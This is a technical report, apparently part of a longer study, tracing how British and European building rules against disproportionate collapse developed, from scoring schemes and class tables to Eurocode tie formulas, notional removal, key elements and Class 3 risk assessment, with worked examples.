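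The four-storey department store that the old rule had not covered shows how the score worked. For a concrete store in a city centre, N is 2, E is 0.3, S is 3 and C is 1. If the structure has no alternative routes for the load, D is 0 and the store scores 4.3, which puts it in category 3. With alternative routes, D rises to 0.5 and the score falls to 3.8, which puts the store in category 2. Allott & Lomax liked that the score rewarded good design in this way.

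The reward is limited, because D is 0.5 only if the structure is visible and easy to inspect. Otherwise D is 0.2, the store scores 4.1, and it stays in category 3. *Proposed Revised Guidance on meeting Compliance with the requirements of building Regulation*, the Building Research Establishment's revision of the scheme, points out that most structures have hidden parts.

### Trials of the score

An engineer at Allott & Lomax who had taken no part in the proposals scored 80 types of building. Six were exempt, 20 fell into category 1, 37 into category 2 and 17 into category 3. Category 3, the highest, included theatres, courts, hospitals, prisons and three of the four educational buildings. The firm thought the educational buildings needed another look but found the other results sensible. The exercise tested only whether the categories looked right to engineers, because there were too few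 collapses to show whether buildings with high scores were more dangerous.

Two engineers could also score the same kind of building differently. Pope gave a department store 4.5, while the engineer in the trial gave one 3.5. They agreed on four of the five letters, but for S Pope used the value for public assembly and the other engineer used the value for trade. This difference moved the store from category 2 to category 3.

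BRE tried to remove such ambiguities. It defined full occupancy as more than 18 hours a day. It judged a structure by how the whole of it behaves, not by its material, because a steel frame with brittle joints is brittle. It also dropped a bonus for buildings without piped gas, since a gas canister in a single room can cause a serious explosion. The limits of 0.7, 2.0 and 4.0 did not change.

The revision left a larger weakness in place. Allott & Lomax had complained that the old rule was based only on the number of storeys, but in their replacement height hardly affected the score above three storeys. N depends on the type of use, so a block with ten flats and a block with two hundred both get 1. For housing of more than three storeys, BRE set S at 3, the value for public assembly, however tall the block. Above three storeys, height affects the score only through E, and in a city centre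 the difference between a building under 10 metres and one over 30 metres is 0.7. BRE scored 16 versions of a 25-storey office, and nine of them fell into category 1. Those nine would have needed only horizontal ties, which is less than the existing rule required for a five-storey office.

Ronan Point was over 30 metres tall, stood in a suburban area and had no alternative routes for the load, so E is 0.5 and D is 0. BRE's trial used a C of 1 for flats, which gives the tower a score of 3.5 and puts it in category 2. BRE's draft guidance, however, lists multi-storey flats as fully occupied, which changes C to 0, raises the score to 4.5 and puts the tower in category 3.

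### A ladder of methods from Europe

The CIRIA formula could have led to a purely numerical rule that required designers of more dangerous buildings to show a lower probability of collapse. According to the notes in DTLR's review, Dr Menzies suggested something similar at the 1999 seminar. He thought a reasonable limit might be one in a million per year for an accident that killed one person, and one in 100 million for an accident that killed several. He also thought tall buildings should probably meet the stricter limit.

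Pope wrote that applying targets of this sort requires a database of recorded incidents, and that no suitable one existed. Without one, a designer could calculate a very small probability but could not give anyone much reason to believe it.

The method for each category came from ENV 1991-2-7, a 1998 European prestandard on impacts and explosions. A prestandard is a trial version that countries can use before they vote on a permanent one. This one had three categories, on the reasoning that designers should examine more hazard scenarios when the consequences of failure are worse. For limited consequences, the designer did not have to consider accidents specifically. For medium consequences, the designer could follow prescriptive rules or do a simplified analysis with steady loads. For large consequences, the prestandard recommended a more extensive study, with dynamic analysis and more realistic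 models of materials where appropriate.

Britain voted against the prestandard because it was dissatisfied with the technical content, but the other members outvoted it. The prestandard gave guidance for particular hazards, such as gas explosions and vehicle impacts, whereas British practice was to provide a general level of robustness whatever the cause of damage. Allott & Lomax still had a practical reason to use the prestandard's categories, because their contract included supplying material for the document that would adapt it to British use.

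The British drafters adopted only part of the prestandard's scheme. They added the exempt category, required horizontal ties where the prestandard required very little, and put the established British rules in the middle. Only the top category was really new to British designers, and its entire provision was a sentence fragment that referred to dynamic analysis in an appendix of the prestandard.

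### From dynamic analysis to risk assessment

BRE called full dynamic analysis "not a viable option", mainly because the load is hard to specify. To calculate how a building moves during an explosion, an engineer has to decide how strong the explosion is and how its pressure changes over time. For an accident that nobody has foreseen, the engineer has no values to enter, and a more refined calculation does not help.

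Pope thought dynamic analysis would be problematic to apply to a department store. In written comments after the seminar, Mrs Colwell noted that the offshore industry used computer models of explosions in steel structures, but that these could not yet handle brickwork and concrete. Such models could have been expected to improve, but the missing load was a deeper problem because better computers would not supply it.

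In its draft, BRE instead asked for a more extensive analysis of how loads travel through the building and which areas a failure would affect. It also wanted designers to consider preventing accidents, protecting the structure from them, and keeping the damage below the category 2 limits. In a note to the working group, BRE suggested a simpler alternative of applying all the category 2 requirements and adding measures to prevent accidents or protect the building.

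The government adopted neither version. Arup's *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011), a later study for the government, reproduces the 2004 text of Approved Document A, the official guidance on meeting the structural parts of the Building Regulations. Under that text, the designer of a building in Class 3, the highest class, should carry out "a systematic risk assessment" covering all reasonably foreseeable normal hazards and any abnormal ones. The designer should then select critical situations, choose the form of the structure and any protective measures, and do the detailed design under the usual codes.

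Neither Allott & Lomax's draft nor BRE's contains the phrase "systematic risk assessment", but the idea had several possible sources. The prestandard's options for its top category included probabilities, an analysis of consequences and dynamic calculations. The government may have kept the first two and dropped the dynamic calculations, which BRE thought unworkable. In 2003 the Standing Committee on Structural Safety, which advises on risks in construction, also saw merit in encouraging a structured risk management process for all buildings.

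The new duty also partly overlapped with the general guidance for all structures. SpecifiedBy's *Approved Document A* (2013), an online copy of a later version, includes guidance that the design of any structure should rest on identifying hazards and assessing risks, and it refers to critical situations and reasonably foreseeable conditions in wording close to that for Class 3. Class 3 differed in that the designer had to do this systematically and include abnormal hazards.

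The change, which replaced a method that engineers could not apply, took effect on 1 December 2004 without instructions for the new assessment. Charles King of the Steel Construction Institute, an industry research body, said in New Steel Construction's *Collapse rules progress to a higher level* that the assessment was "not very clear" and that designers would have to rely on a sense of what was reasonable. Five years later, Harding and Carpenter still described guidance as urgently needed in *Disproportionate collapse of 'Class 3' buildings*.

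### The table that replaced the score

The legal duty, Requirement A3, still required only that an accident not cause a disproportionate collapse. In 2004 it began to apply to buildings of any height. Arup traces this partly to a gap left in 1994, when the government repealed a separate rule on long-span roofs in low buildings. The Standing Committee had warned that some of these buildings were now vulnerable.

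The government decided what each building needed by using a table that sorted buildings into four classes (1, 2A, 2B and 3) by occupancy, number of storeys and floor area. The designer looked up the building's class instead of calculating anything. The table's results often differed from those of the score.

| Building | Score in the trials | Category by score | Class in the 2004 table |
|---|---|---|---|
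| Concrete flats, 25 storeys | 2.5 to 4.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Offices, 25 storeys | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Concrete department store, 4 storeys | 3.0 to 4.3 | 2 or 3 | 2B, or 3 with more than 5,000 m² per storey |
| Concrete school, 1 storey | 3.0 to 4.3 | 2 or 3 | 2A |
| High-risk research and production building | 2.3 | 2 | 3 if it contains hazardous substances or processes |

The table is more plausible for tall flats and offices, where a collapse could kill far more people than one in a low building of the same type. It also handles dangerous contents better, because the score had no term for them and so was the same for a high-risk production building as for a bank, at 2.3.

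Engineers at the seminar had already asked for something simple. Professor Narayanan said that not every designer should have to use a graph, and Mr Cox, who worked in building control, asked how inspectors could accept anything other than full occupation. Arup calls storeys and floor area convenient proxies for occupancy and evacuation time. They are less exact than a count of people but easier to define, and a designer cannot lower a building's class with optimistic assumptions about opening hours.

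The government gave up the score's reward for good structure. In the table, a 16-storey block is in Class 3 regardless of how many columns support it. But the reward was partly circular. A ten-storey concrete office in a suburb scored 2.3 if it relied on single members and 1.8 if it had other routes for the load. A designer who declared that those routes existed moved the office into category 1, where nobody had to check them by calculating what would happen if a column were removed.

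Arup notes that CEN's 2006 standard on accidental actions copied most of the British requirements word for word. Those requirements had drawn on an idea from an earlier European draft.

### Abrupt steps between categories

Several people at the 1999 seminar worried about the boundaries between categories. Mr Tietz asked how much it would cost to move up a category, and Dr Somerville asked where to draw the line. Dr Desai, from the government department, answered that a matrix would replace lines such as the five-storey limit. This did little to address the concern, because a matrix has boundaries too.

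Allott & Lomax had curved the category boundaries at the ends of their chart to soften them. BRE straightened them because the curves pushed some buildings into a higher category than their scores justified. The values of the letters were also so coarse that 21 of the 80 buildings in the first trial scored exactly 2.0 or 4.0, so their category depended on whether a score on the boundary belonged to the category below or above. BRE assigned such scores to the category below, but one heading in its draft also put 4.0 in category 3.

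The adopted table has a similar difficulty, since people disagree about what counts as a storey. Arup compares two industry guides on mezzanines, which are partial floors between two full ones. The Steel Construction Institute's guide counts a mezzanine as a storey only if it covers more than 20 per cent of the building's footprint. Under the guide from NHBC, which provides warranties for new homes, designers can leave a mezzanine out of the count only if it covers no more than 20 per cent of the footprint or 20 m², whichever is smaller. A 60 m² mezzanine in a building with a 500 m² footprint is therefore a storey under the NHBC guide but not under the Steel Construction Institute's.

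Such details can change the work required. *Building regulations determination 45 1 232* describes a dispute over mezzanine rooms that an applicant proposed in the roof space of a residential block. The council treated the building as Class 2B and wanted full structural calculations, while the applicant questioned whether the rooms moved it out of Class 2A.

Some steps between classes are bigger than others. *Masonry design for disproportionate collapse requirements under Regulation A3*, a technical note for designers, describes the move from Class 1 to 2A as a small one that standard connections between floors and walls will often cover. In Class 2B, a designer who uses vertical ties has to run reinforcing steel through the masonry down to the foundations, so one more storey can change how the walls are built.

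The step into Class 3 is harder to make gradual because it changes the method. A code can require slightly more strength for each added storey, but a designer either carries out a risk assessment or does not. The new method could also replace the old protection instead of adding to it. The designer of a 15-storey block has to provide ties or show that the building can lose a column. For a 16-storey block, the 2004 guidance specifies a risk assessment and refers to the same codes for the detailed design, but does not plainly repeat those requirements, so a careless assessment could leave the taller building with less protection.

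A speaker at the seminar anticipated this problem, objecting that it was more usual to carry the rules from one category into the next one up. BRE's note had proposed doing this for category 3. After the table came into force, Way's *Systematic Risk Assessments for Class 3 Buildings*, written for the Steel Construction Institute, similarly advised that Class 3 buildings should have at least the structural measures required in Class 2B. If designers follow this advice, adding a sixteenth storey still sharply increases the work, but the building keeps the protection it would have had with fifteen.

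## What do the Eurocodes require of buildings below the highest class?

Below Class 3, designers can make a building robust by following fixed rules. EN 1991-1-7, CEN's 2006 standard on accidental actions, requires only normal design in Class 1 and adds horizontal ties in Class 2a. In Class 2b, the designer either provides both horizontal and vertical ties or checks that the building can withstand the loss of any one column or length of wall. A second generation of Eurocodes, now replacing this standard, moves the robustness strategies to another volume and leaves more decisions to national authorities and clients.

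The binding part of the 2006 text requires designers to reduce the potential for failure from an unspecified cause. They can do so with prescribed details such as ties, with a structure that stays stable after losing a member, or with key elements. After an accident, the building must stand at least long enough for people to get out and rescuers to work. The formulas and limits are in Annex A, which is "informative", so each country decides whether to use it. Britain made the annex effectively compulsory, and designers there should follow it wherever the Eurocodes for particular materials have no specific requirement (Andre, Anghileri and colleagues, 2024, *Guidance on the design for structural robustness*, European Commission Joint Research Centre).

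### The four classes

The table gives the main examples from Annex A and the duties that go with each class.

| Class | Examples | What the designer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single-occupancy houses up to 4 storeys; farm buildings; buildings that people rarely enter, if they stand at least 1.5 times their own height away from other buildings and from places where people go | Normal design only |
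| 2a | Single-occupancy houses of 5 storeys; hotels, flats and offices up to 4 storeys; industrial buildings up to 3 storeys; shops up to 3 storeys with less than 1,000 m² per storey; single-storey schools; public buildings up to 2 storeys with no more than 2,000 m² per storey | Provide horizontal ties, or anchor the floors to the walls |
| 2b | Hotels, flats and offices of 5 to 15 storeys; schools of 2 to 15 storeys; shops of 4 to 15 storeys; hospitals up to 3 storeys; car parks up to 6 storeys; public buildings with 2,000 to 5,000 m² per storey | Provide horizontal and vertical ties; or check notional removal, with key elements where too much would fall |
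| 3 | Buildings beyond the limits of Class 2; buildings that admit the public in significant numbers; stadiums for more than 5,000 spectators; buildings with hazardous substances or processes | Carry out a systematic risk assessment |

A building's class depends on its use as well as its height. A hotel can have up to 15 storeys without being in Class 3, but a hospital can have only three. A building with several uses takes the class of its most demanding use. Designers can leave basement storeys out of the count if those storeys meet the Class 2b requirements, and they can put a structurally separate low wing in a lower class than the main building.

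Some buildings fit no entry in the table of classes. A three-storey shop with 1,500 m² on each storey is too large for Class 2a, but the Class 2b entry for shops starts at four storeys and the entry for public buildings starts at 2,000 m². Class 2b is still the sensible choice. CEN also gives no figure for "significant numbers" of the public. Andre and colleagues attribute such ambiguity to the lack of a measured quantity separating the classes. By contrast, the international standard ISO 2394 has five classes and uses the expected number of deaths as an indicator.

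In a note, CEN lets designers move a building into a lower class to account for preventive or protective measures. This fits poorly with a scale based on consequences, because removing the gas supply makes an explosion less likely but doesn't reduce the number of people a collapse would kill. BRE had removed a similar bonus from the British scoring scheme.

### Horizontal ties in a frame

In a framed building, horizontal ties run around the edge of every floor and the roof, and across the inside in two directions at right angles. They must be continuous, and at least 30 per cent of them must lie close to the lines of columns and walls. A beam that carries the floor can also serve as a tie. SteelConstruction.info, a technical website for designers of steel buildings, recommends using every beam in a Class 2a building as a tie. Much of the extra work is then making the beams' end connections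 strong enough to resist a pull.

Each tie and its end connections must resist the following force:

Internal tie: T_i = 0.8 (g_k + ψq_k) s L, or 75 kN if that is greater

Perimeter tie: T_p = 0.4 (g_k + ψq_k) s L, or 75 kN if that is greater

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T_i, T_p | Tensile force on an internal or perimeter tie, in kN |
| g_k | Characteristic permanent load, mainly the weight of the floor, in kN/m² |
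| q_k | Characteristic variable load, such as people and furniture, in kN/m² |
| ψ | Share of the variable load that the designer assumes to be present during the accident |
| s | Spacing of the ties, in metres |
| L | Span of the tie, in metres |

CEN's own example is a six-storey department store with a permanent load of 3 kN/m², a variable load of 5 kN/m² and a ψ of 0.5. One internal beam spans 6 metres. The next beams are 3 metres away on one side and 2 metres away on the other, so the average spacing is 2.5 metres:

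T_i = 0.8 × (3 + 0.5 × 5) × 2.5 × 6 = 66 kN

This is below the 75 kN minimum, so the designer uses 75 kN, the weight of about 7.5 tonnes. With a ψ of 0.7, the formula would give 78 kN, and the designer would use that instead.

In a larger bay with the same loads, 9-metre beams might be spaced 3 metres apart. The tie force for an internal beam is then 0.8 × 5.5 × 3 × 9 = 119 kN, which a single 20 mm reinforcing bar could carry. A perimeter tie with the same span and spacing comes to 59 kN, so the minimum of 75 kN applies. Each calculation takes no more than a minute and doesn't involve the rest of the building.

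The Eurocode for concrete has its own value for internal ties in floors with a screed (a levelling layer on top of the slab). It recommends 20 kN per metre of width, whatever the load. A concrete store with the same layout as CEN's example would therefore need 50 kN across the 2.5-metre strip instead of 75 kN. The concrete code also calls for vertical ties in panel buildings of five storeys or more, the same threshold as Britain's 1970 amendment. Andre and colleagues list the conflicting tie strengths among the flaws of the current standards.

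### Where the factor of 0.8 might come from

Andre and colleagues found no published derivation of the tie formulas. They offer a possible one for internal ties, based on work by the engineer Vrouwenvelder. Suppose an accident removes a column from the middle of a floor with 6-metre bays, and the floor sags by 2 metres at that point. Four ties, two in each direction, now hold the floor up there. Each tie drops 2 metres over a horizontal distance of 6 metres, so about 0.32 of its tension acts upward. If R is the floor load that the column used to carry, each tie needs a strength of R / (4 × 0.32), or about 0.78R.

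That is very close to the 0.8 in the formula, but the sag is unrealistically large for reinforced concrete. A stiffer floor would sag less, so its ties would lie flatter and have to carry more tension. If the floor sagged by only 1 metre, each tie would need a strength of about 1.5R, nearly twice what the formula prescribes.

Molkens, a member of the team that drafted new robustness proposals, gets an even less plausible result in *Upcoming robustness rules according to Eurocodes, challenges and opportunities for steel constructions*. If ties in one direction carry the whole load, as Molkens assumes, the beams must hang at about 32 degrees for a factor of 0.8 to be enough, compared with 18 degrees in the first calculation.

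The US Department of Defense assumes a smaller rotation and requires much stronger ties. A beam can serve as a tie only if its connections can carry the force while rotated by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The required force per metre of width is 3 times the floor load times the span, where the floor load is 1.2 times the permanent load plus 0.5 times the variable load. For CEN's department store, this gives 3 × 6.1 × 6 = 110 kN per metre, or about 275 kN for the 2.5-metre strip, which is nearly four times the European minimum.

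The European rules don't require any particular ability to rotate. SteelConstruction.info defends them as leading to adequate buildings, but accepts that they don't fully describe the mechanics. This defence is partly convincing, because ties do more than hold up a sagging floor. When an explosion pushes a column sideways, the beams tied to it help keep it in place, so it can keep carrying its load. Ties also stop beams from spreading apart and dropping the floor units between them. Neither effect depends on a 2-metre sag. Tests have to establish whether such ties can also support a floor that has lost its column.

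### Ties in walls and vertical ties

Buildings with load-bearing walls have different rules. In Class 2a, the designer arranges the walls in cells, like the compartments of a box, and anchors the floors to them. In Class 2b, continuous ties run through the floors in both directions and around the edges, within 1.2 metres of the edge of the slab. Their strength depends on a basic force, F_t, in kN per metre:

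F_t = 20 + 4n_s, or 60 if that is less

Here n_s is the number of storeys. A five-storey block has an F_t of 40 kN/m, and the force reaches its maximum of 60 kN/m at ten storeys. Perimeter ties must resist F_t. Internal ties must resist the greater of F_t and this amount:

F_t × (g_k + ψq_k) / 7.5 × z / 5

The length z is the greatest distance in metres, measured along the tie, between the walls or columns that support the floor, up to a limit of five times the clear storey height. For a ten-storey block with walls 6 metres apart and a floor load of 6.5 kN/m², the second amount is 60 × 0.87 × 1.2 = 62 kN/m, so the designer provides slightly more than the basic force of 60 kN/m.

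These forces are similar to the 42.5 kN per metre that a tie would need to resist the standard explosion pressure of 34 kN/m² on a wall 2.5 metres high. The force for a five-storey block is just below that figure, and the force for a block of six storeys or more is above it.

Vertical ties run continuously from the foundations to the roof. In a frame, each column must resist a pull equal to the largest load it receives from any one storey. If a column supports 54 m² of floor on each storey, loaded to 5.5 kN/m², the vertical tie must carry 297 kN, or about 30 tonnes. Vertical ties let the columns above a lost column hang from the structure overhead, and they make it harder for an explosion to lift the floor above.

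For load-bearing walls, the vertical tie must resist the greater of 100 kN per metre of wall and this force, in newtons:

T = (34A / 8000) × (H / t)²

A is the wall's horizontal cross-sectional area in mm², H is its clear height and t is its thickness. For a one-metre length of wall that is 200 mm thick and 2.5 metres high, A is 200,000 mm² and H/t is 12.5, so the force is about 133,000 newtons, or 133 kN.

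The formula follows from the pressure that the British ministry chose in 1968. A pressure of 34 kN/m² on a wall 2.5 metres high causes a bending moment of 34 × 2.5² / 8 = 26.6 kNm per metre of wall at mid-height. Dividing that by the 0.2-metre thickness gives 133 kN, the same as the formula. The tie force, acting across the thickness of the wall, is therefore enough to balance an explosion of the standard size. For masonry, CEN also requires the wall to be at least 150 mm thick and no taller than 20 times its thickness, with ties no more than 5 metres apart.

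### Notional removal and the damage limit

The tie formulas use only loads, dimensions and the number of storeys, so two buildings with the same values get the same ties even if one has far better alternative routes for the load. Notional removal, the other option in Class 2b, requires the designer to analyse how the building would collapse. The designer deletes one supporting member at a time, in each storey, and checks that the building remains stable and that not too much of it falls.

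In a frame, the member is a length of column between two storeys, or a beam that supports a column. In a reinforced concrete wall, it is a length of up to 2.25 times the storey height, as in the British rule of 1970. In an outer masonry wall, it is the length between the columns or cross-walls that brace it. A ten-storey building with 24 columns on each storey has 240 column lengths to consider, although many of these cases are alike if the layout is regular.

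SteelConstruction.info divides the check into four steps:

1. Remove a length of column from the model of the building.
2. Find the area of floor that would collapse.
3. Check that the floors higher up can bridge over the missing column.
4. Check that the floor below can carry the debris.

CEN recommends limiting the collapse to 15 per cent of the floor or 100 m², whichever is less, in each of two adjacent storeys. Countries can set their own limit.

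| Floor area | 15 per cent of the floor | Limit per storey | Limit over two storeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m² | 90 m² | 90 m² | 180 m² |
| 1,000 m² | 150 m² | 100 m² | 200 m² |

The 100 m² limit governs on floors larger than 667 m². On a floor of 5,000 m², it allows the loss of only 2 per cent.

Suppose that both buildings in the table have columns 6 metres apart in each direction, so each bay covers 36 m², and that only the floor directly above a missing column cannot bridge the gap. Losing an interior column would bring down the four bays around it, or 144 m², which is too much in either building. Losing an edge column would bring down two bays, or 72 m², which is acceptable in both if the floor below can carry the debris. With columns 7.5 metres apart, losing an edge column would bring down 112.5 m², and both buildings would fail the check at the edge as well.

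The two-storey limit matters at least as much as the percentage. At Ronan Point, the collapse affected about 9 per cent of the building's volume, so the average floor lost less than 15 per cent of its area. The building would still have failed the check by a wide margin, because the collapse extended from the roof to the podium.

Andre and colleagues find no background document for the 15 per cent limit. They add that CEN gives no clear criteria for measuring the affected area and little guidance on how to carry out the removal. The US Department of Defense gives more detailed instructions, specifying which columns and walls to remove, what loads to apply, which methods of analysis to use and how far members may deform. For the simpler analyses, it also increases the load on the floors above the removed column or wall, partly to account for the dynamic effect of a sudden loss. Without such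 instructions, two European engineers could check the same building and disagree about whether it passes.

### Key elements

In the 6-metre example, the interior columns fail the check. The designer can make the beams strong enough to bridge the gap left by a lost column, or treat each of those columns as a key element. A key element must withstand a recommended load of 34 kN/m², applied horizontally and vertically, one direction at a time. Key-element design reduces the chance of losing the column, whereas the other two methods limit the damage if it is lost.

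On a column 3 metres high and 0.3 metres wide, the pressure produces a load of 34 × 0.3 = 10.2 kN per metre of height, or about 31 kN in total. If the floors hold the column at the top and bottom, the bending moment at mid-height is 10.2 × 3² / 8 = 11.5 kNm.

The load is much greater if wall panels are attached to the column. If the column receives the pressure on a 3-metre width of wall, including its own face, the load rises to 102 kN per metre of height and the bending moment to 115 kNm, ten times the values for the column's face alone. CEN therefore allows the designer to consider how strong the panels and their fixings are. If the panels break away at 5 kN/m², they can pass on no more than 5 × 2.7 = 13.5 kN per metre. Even if that load coincided with the full pressure on the column's own face, the total would be 23.7 kN per metre and the moment about 27 kNm. Weak cladding can make a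 key element easier to design. SteelConstruction.info advises designers to look for the combination that puts the most load on the column, and says this depends heavily on engineering judgement.

Andre and colleagues question the use of one pressure, based on a gas explosion in a home, for every kind of building and hazard. They consider key elements suitable and cost-effective where a structure has few of them and no alternative route for the load. But a load above the design value could still destroy a key element, and an event that severe may also badly damage the elements around it. The US Department of Defense does not accept a stronger column as a remedy for a failed removal check. The designer has to change the structure until it passes. The department also requires extra local strength in certain columns and walls, so that they bend before they break.

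### The second generation

In 2023, CEN moved the robustness strategies from the volume on accidental actions to EN 1990, the basic volume of the series. They fit better there because they apply whatever caused the damage. An amendment in March 2026 renumbered the volume EN 1990-1 and added rules for structures such as towers, silos and coastal works. CEN does not list any change to robustness among the amendment's main changes.

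The new Eurocode text explicitly requires robustness. *The Second Generation Eurocodes* (2025), a set of workshop slides from the Joint Research Centre, reproduces the clause. In a note to the clause, however, CEN assumes that most structures designed to the Eurocodes are already robust enough. Designers should take further measures when the relevant authority specifies them or, if it has not, when the parties to a project agree on them.

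This is close to the Institution of Structural Engineers' 1969 argument that the existing rules, properly followed, were enough for framed buildings. Molkens comments that the wording weakens the objectives, and mentions legal issues in some countries. A government that wants firmer rules can impose them through its national annex or building law.

Annex E of EN 1990, which is again informative, gives the guidance on extra measures. Its three main strategies are alternative routes for the load, key members (the new name for key elements), and segmentation. CEN's 2023 draft of the volume on accidental actions reproduces the annex's table of strategies. Prescriptive rules, the category that included ties in 2006, now appear as one way to provide alternative routes for the load.

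Segmentation divides a structure into parts so that a collapse stops at a planned boundary. *Updating Eurocode 5*, by Palma, Munch Andersen and Dietsch, describes draft guidance for segmenting timber structures with "fuse elements", which are meant to give way before a falling part can pull down the next one. Ties pass load on to neighbouring parts, so in a long, low building, strong ties from end to end could spread a collapse that a deliberate break would have stopped. A designer might use ties within each part and breaks between the parts.

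The volume on accidental actions, published as EN 1991-1-7:2025, still gives the forces for ties and key members. CEN's foreword to the published edition lists the same four main changes as the 2023 draft, none of which changes the size of those forces. The 2006 formulas may therefore be unchanged, but designers should take the values from the published text. After the draft, CEN replaced two sections, one on general strategies and one on identified accidents, with a single section on identified accidents.

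The draft also included the old class table, relabelled as a classification for internal explosions. The published edition still has a section on consequence classes, where countries can make two choices of their own, one fewer than in the draft. EN 1990 has two new general classes, CC0 below the old range and CC4 above it. For CC0, designers can use either the Eurocodes or other provisions.

Specialists have proposed much stronger ties. Molkens presents a formula that accounts for how far a connection can rotate and for the jolt when a column is suddenly lost. With cautious values, it requires ties to resist five times the floor load on the lost column, compared with 0.8 times in the 2006 standard. For the beam in the department store, the force would rise from 66 to about 410 kN. Molkens expects designers to reduce this figure where they can show that the floor also resists by bending or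 that its connections are especially ductile. CEN plans a supporting document combining the project teams' work with the Joint Research Centre's background material.

### What applies in England

Requirement A3 is still the law in England, and Approved Document A explains how to comply with it. According to SteelConstruction.info, the Approved Document's classes differ only slightly from those in the 2006 Eurocode, and it has the same limit of 15 per cent or 100 m². Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have essentially the same requirement under their own regulations.

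Both generations of the Eurocodes are currently available. Under the British edition of CEN's 2025 standard, the first generation applies until 30 March 2028, unless the relevant authority or the project specification states otherwise. The British Standards Institution will withdraw the 2006 standard on that date, and the other CEN members must also withdraw conflicting national standards by the end of that month. Until then, a designer who combines volumes from the two generations must ensure that the result is at least as reliable as the first generation requires.

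The more cautious wording in EN 1990 does not change English law. After March 2028, the official guidance for a ten-storey block of flats will still call for ties, a removal check or key elements, unless the government revises Approved Document A.

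## What does the systematic risk assessment for the highest class involve?

A 16-storey block of flats, a four-storey hospital and a stadium for more than 5,000 people are all in Class 3. Their designers have to work out what could go wrong with the particular building, how likely and how harmful each event would be, and whether the design makes that risk acceptable. CEN describes the procedure in Annex B of its 2006 standard on accidental actions. The annex is advisory and leaves most of the limits to national authorities and clients. British engineers have added their own guidance, most of which recommends keeping the Class 2b measures as a minimum.

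### Two wordings of the duty

Annex A, the robustness annex of CEN's 2006 standard, describes the duty in one sentence, which calls for a systematic risk assessment that takes account of "both foreseeable and unforeseeable hazards". Under the 2013 version of Approved Document A, the assessment should cover all normal hazards that may reasonably be foreseen, "together with any abnormal hazards".

Nobody can list an unforeseeable hazard, so the European duty makes sense only if a designer can guard against such hazards without listing them. Annex B later describes how to do this. The British wording avoids this problem but doesn't define abnormal hazards. Way finds the distinction between normal and abnormal hazards unclear and advises engineers to include every accidental hazard they can reasonably foresee. On that reading, the British duty is narrower than the European one, although Approved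 Document A also refers designers to the Eurocode annexes for further guidance.

The main text of the 2006 standard is less definite than its annex. Under Clause 3.4, the designer of a Class 3 building should examine the specific case to decide what level of reliability it needs and how deep the structural analysis should go, which may require a risk analysis. The designer therefore starts by deciding how much analysis to do, whereas the code specifies this for Class 2b. For internal explosions, however, CEN says that designers should use a dynamic analysis in Class 3. BRE had rejected that method for the British rules because engineers cannot specify the load.

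Under Approved Document A, the Class 3 assessment should also cover whether the building needs earthquake design, which British buildings in lower classes usually do not. For buildings that fit no class, or whose collapse would be serious enough to need particular study, the document also allows designers to use Allott & Lomax's score or BRE's revision of it. The table was chosen over the score in 2004.

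### From scope to consequences

Under Annex B, the assessor first writes down the purpose of the analysis, every assumption and simplification, and the relevant technical, environmental, organisational and human circumstances.

The next task, which CEN calls crucial, is to identify the hazards. CEN mentions techniques such as fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the fall of a roof, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a cause and works forward. Besides explosions and impacts, CEN's examples of hazards include ordinary loads that are unusually high, members that are weak because of errors or deterioration, ground that differs from what the designer assumed, and "unspecified accidental actions".

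The assessor then forms scenarios, each combining a leading hazard with one or more accompanying conditions at a particular time. A lorry hitting a column under an empty stand is therefore a different scenario from the same impact during a match. CEN wants the assessor to consider how people use the building, who inspects it, and where it is most vulnerable.

This descriptive work is always necessary. Only where relevant and practicable does the assessor also estimate the probability of each unwanted event and its consequences in deaths, injuries, money, environmental damage or disruption. CEN warns that the probabilities usually rest at least partly on judgement and may differ substantially from actual failure frequencies. The assessor can stop when more detail would not help the decision or when there are no more data to use, but should then recheck the assumptions and measure how much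 the result depends on them.

### The risk formula and a small stadium

CEN's formula for the total risk is:

R = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) Σⱼ Σₖ P(Dⱼ | Hᵢ) P(Sₖ | Dⱼ) C(Sₖ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(Hᵢ) | Probability of hazard i in the chosen period, here one year |
| P(Dⱼ \| Hᵢ) | Probability of damage j if hazard i occurs |
| P(Sₖ \| Dⱼ) | Probability that the damaged structure ends in state k, such as a partial collapse |
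| C(Sₖ) | Consequences of that state |

This is the product of hazard, local damage and spread introduced at the start of the report, multiplied by the consequences and summed over every combination.

Suppose a football club builds a stand for 8,000 spectators. It rests on eight columns beside a road and has a gas kitchen underneath. The figures in this example are invented.

CEN estimates vehicle impacts on a column by multiplying the traffic by the chance per kilometre that a vehicle leaves the road, and then by the length of road from which it would hit the column. If 1,000 lorries pass each day, 365,000 pass each year. Each has a 1 in 10 million chance per kilometre of veering towards the stand, at an angle of 10 degrees. At that angle, a column 0.6 metres wide is in the path of lorries from 0.6 / sin 10° = 3.5 metres of road. The yearly number of impacts is 365,000 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.0035 =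 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for one column, and about 1 in 1,000 for eight. Arup reports a published rate of 6 in 10,000 a year for vehicle collisions with a building, but notes that the source does not justify this number.

The force of the impact depends on how far the lorry travels after leaving the road:

F = √(mk(v₀² − 2as))

Here m is the lorry's mass, k its stiffness, v₀ its speed on leaving the road, a its deceleration and s the distance it covers. For example, a 20-tonne lorry might have a stiffness of 300 kN per metre, leave the road at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and decelerate at 4 metres per second squared. If the columns are 3 metres from the line of traffic, the lorry travels 17.3 metres at its shallow angle and hits them with a force of about 720 kN. If the columns were 5 metres away, the lorry would have to travel 28.8 metres to reach them, but it would stop after 28.1. A faster lorry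 could still hit them.

For the rest of the example, the columns stay at 3 metres. An impact has a 0.1 chance of destroying one column. The kitchen has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion each year. An explosion destroys one column with a probability of 0.2 and two columns with a probability of 0.1. If one column is destroyed, part of the stand falls with a probability of 0.4 and the whole stand with a probability of 0.1. If two are destroyed, each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.5.

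| Damage | Yearly probability of the damage | Part of the stand falls | The whole stand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry destroys one column | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Explosion destroys one column | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
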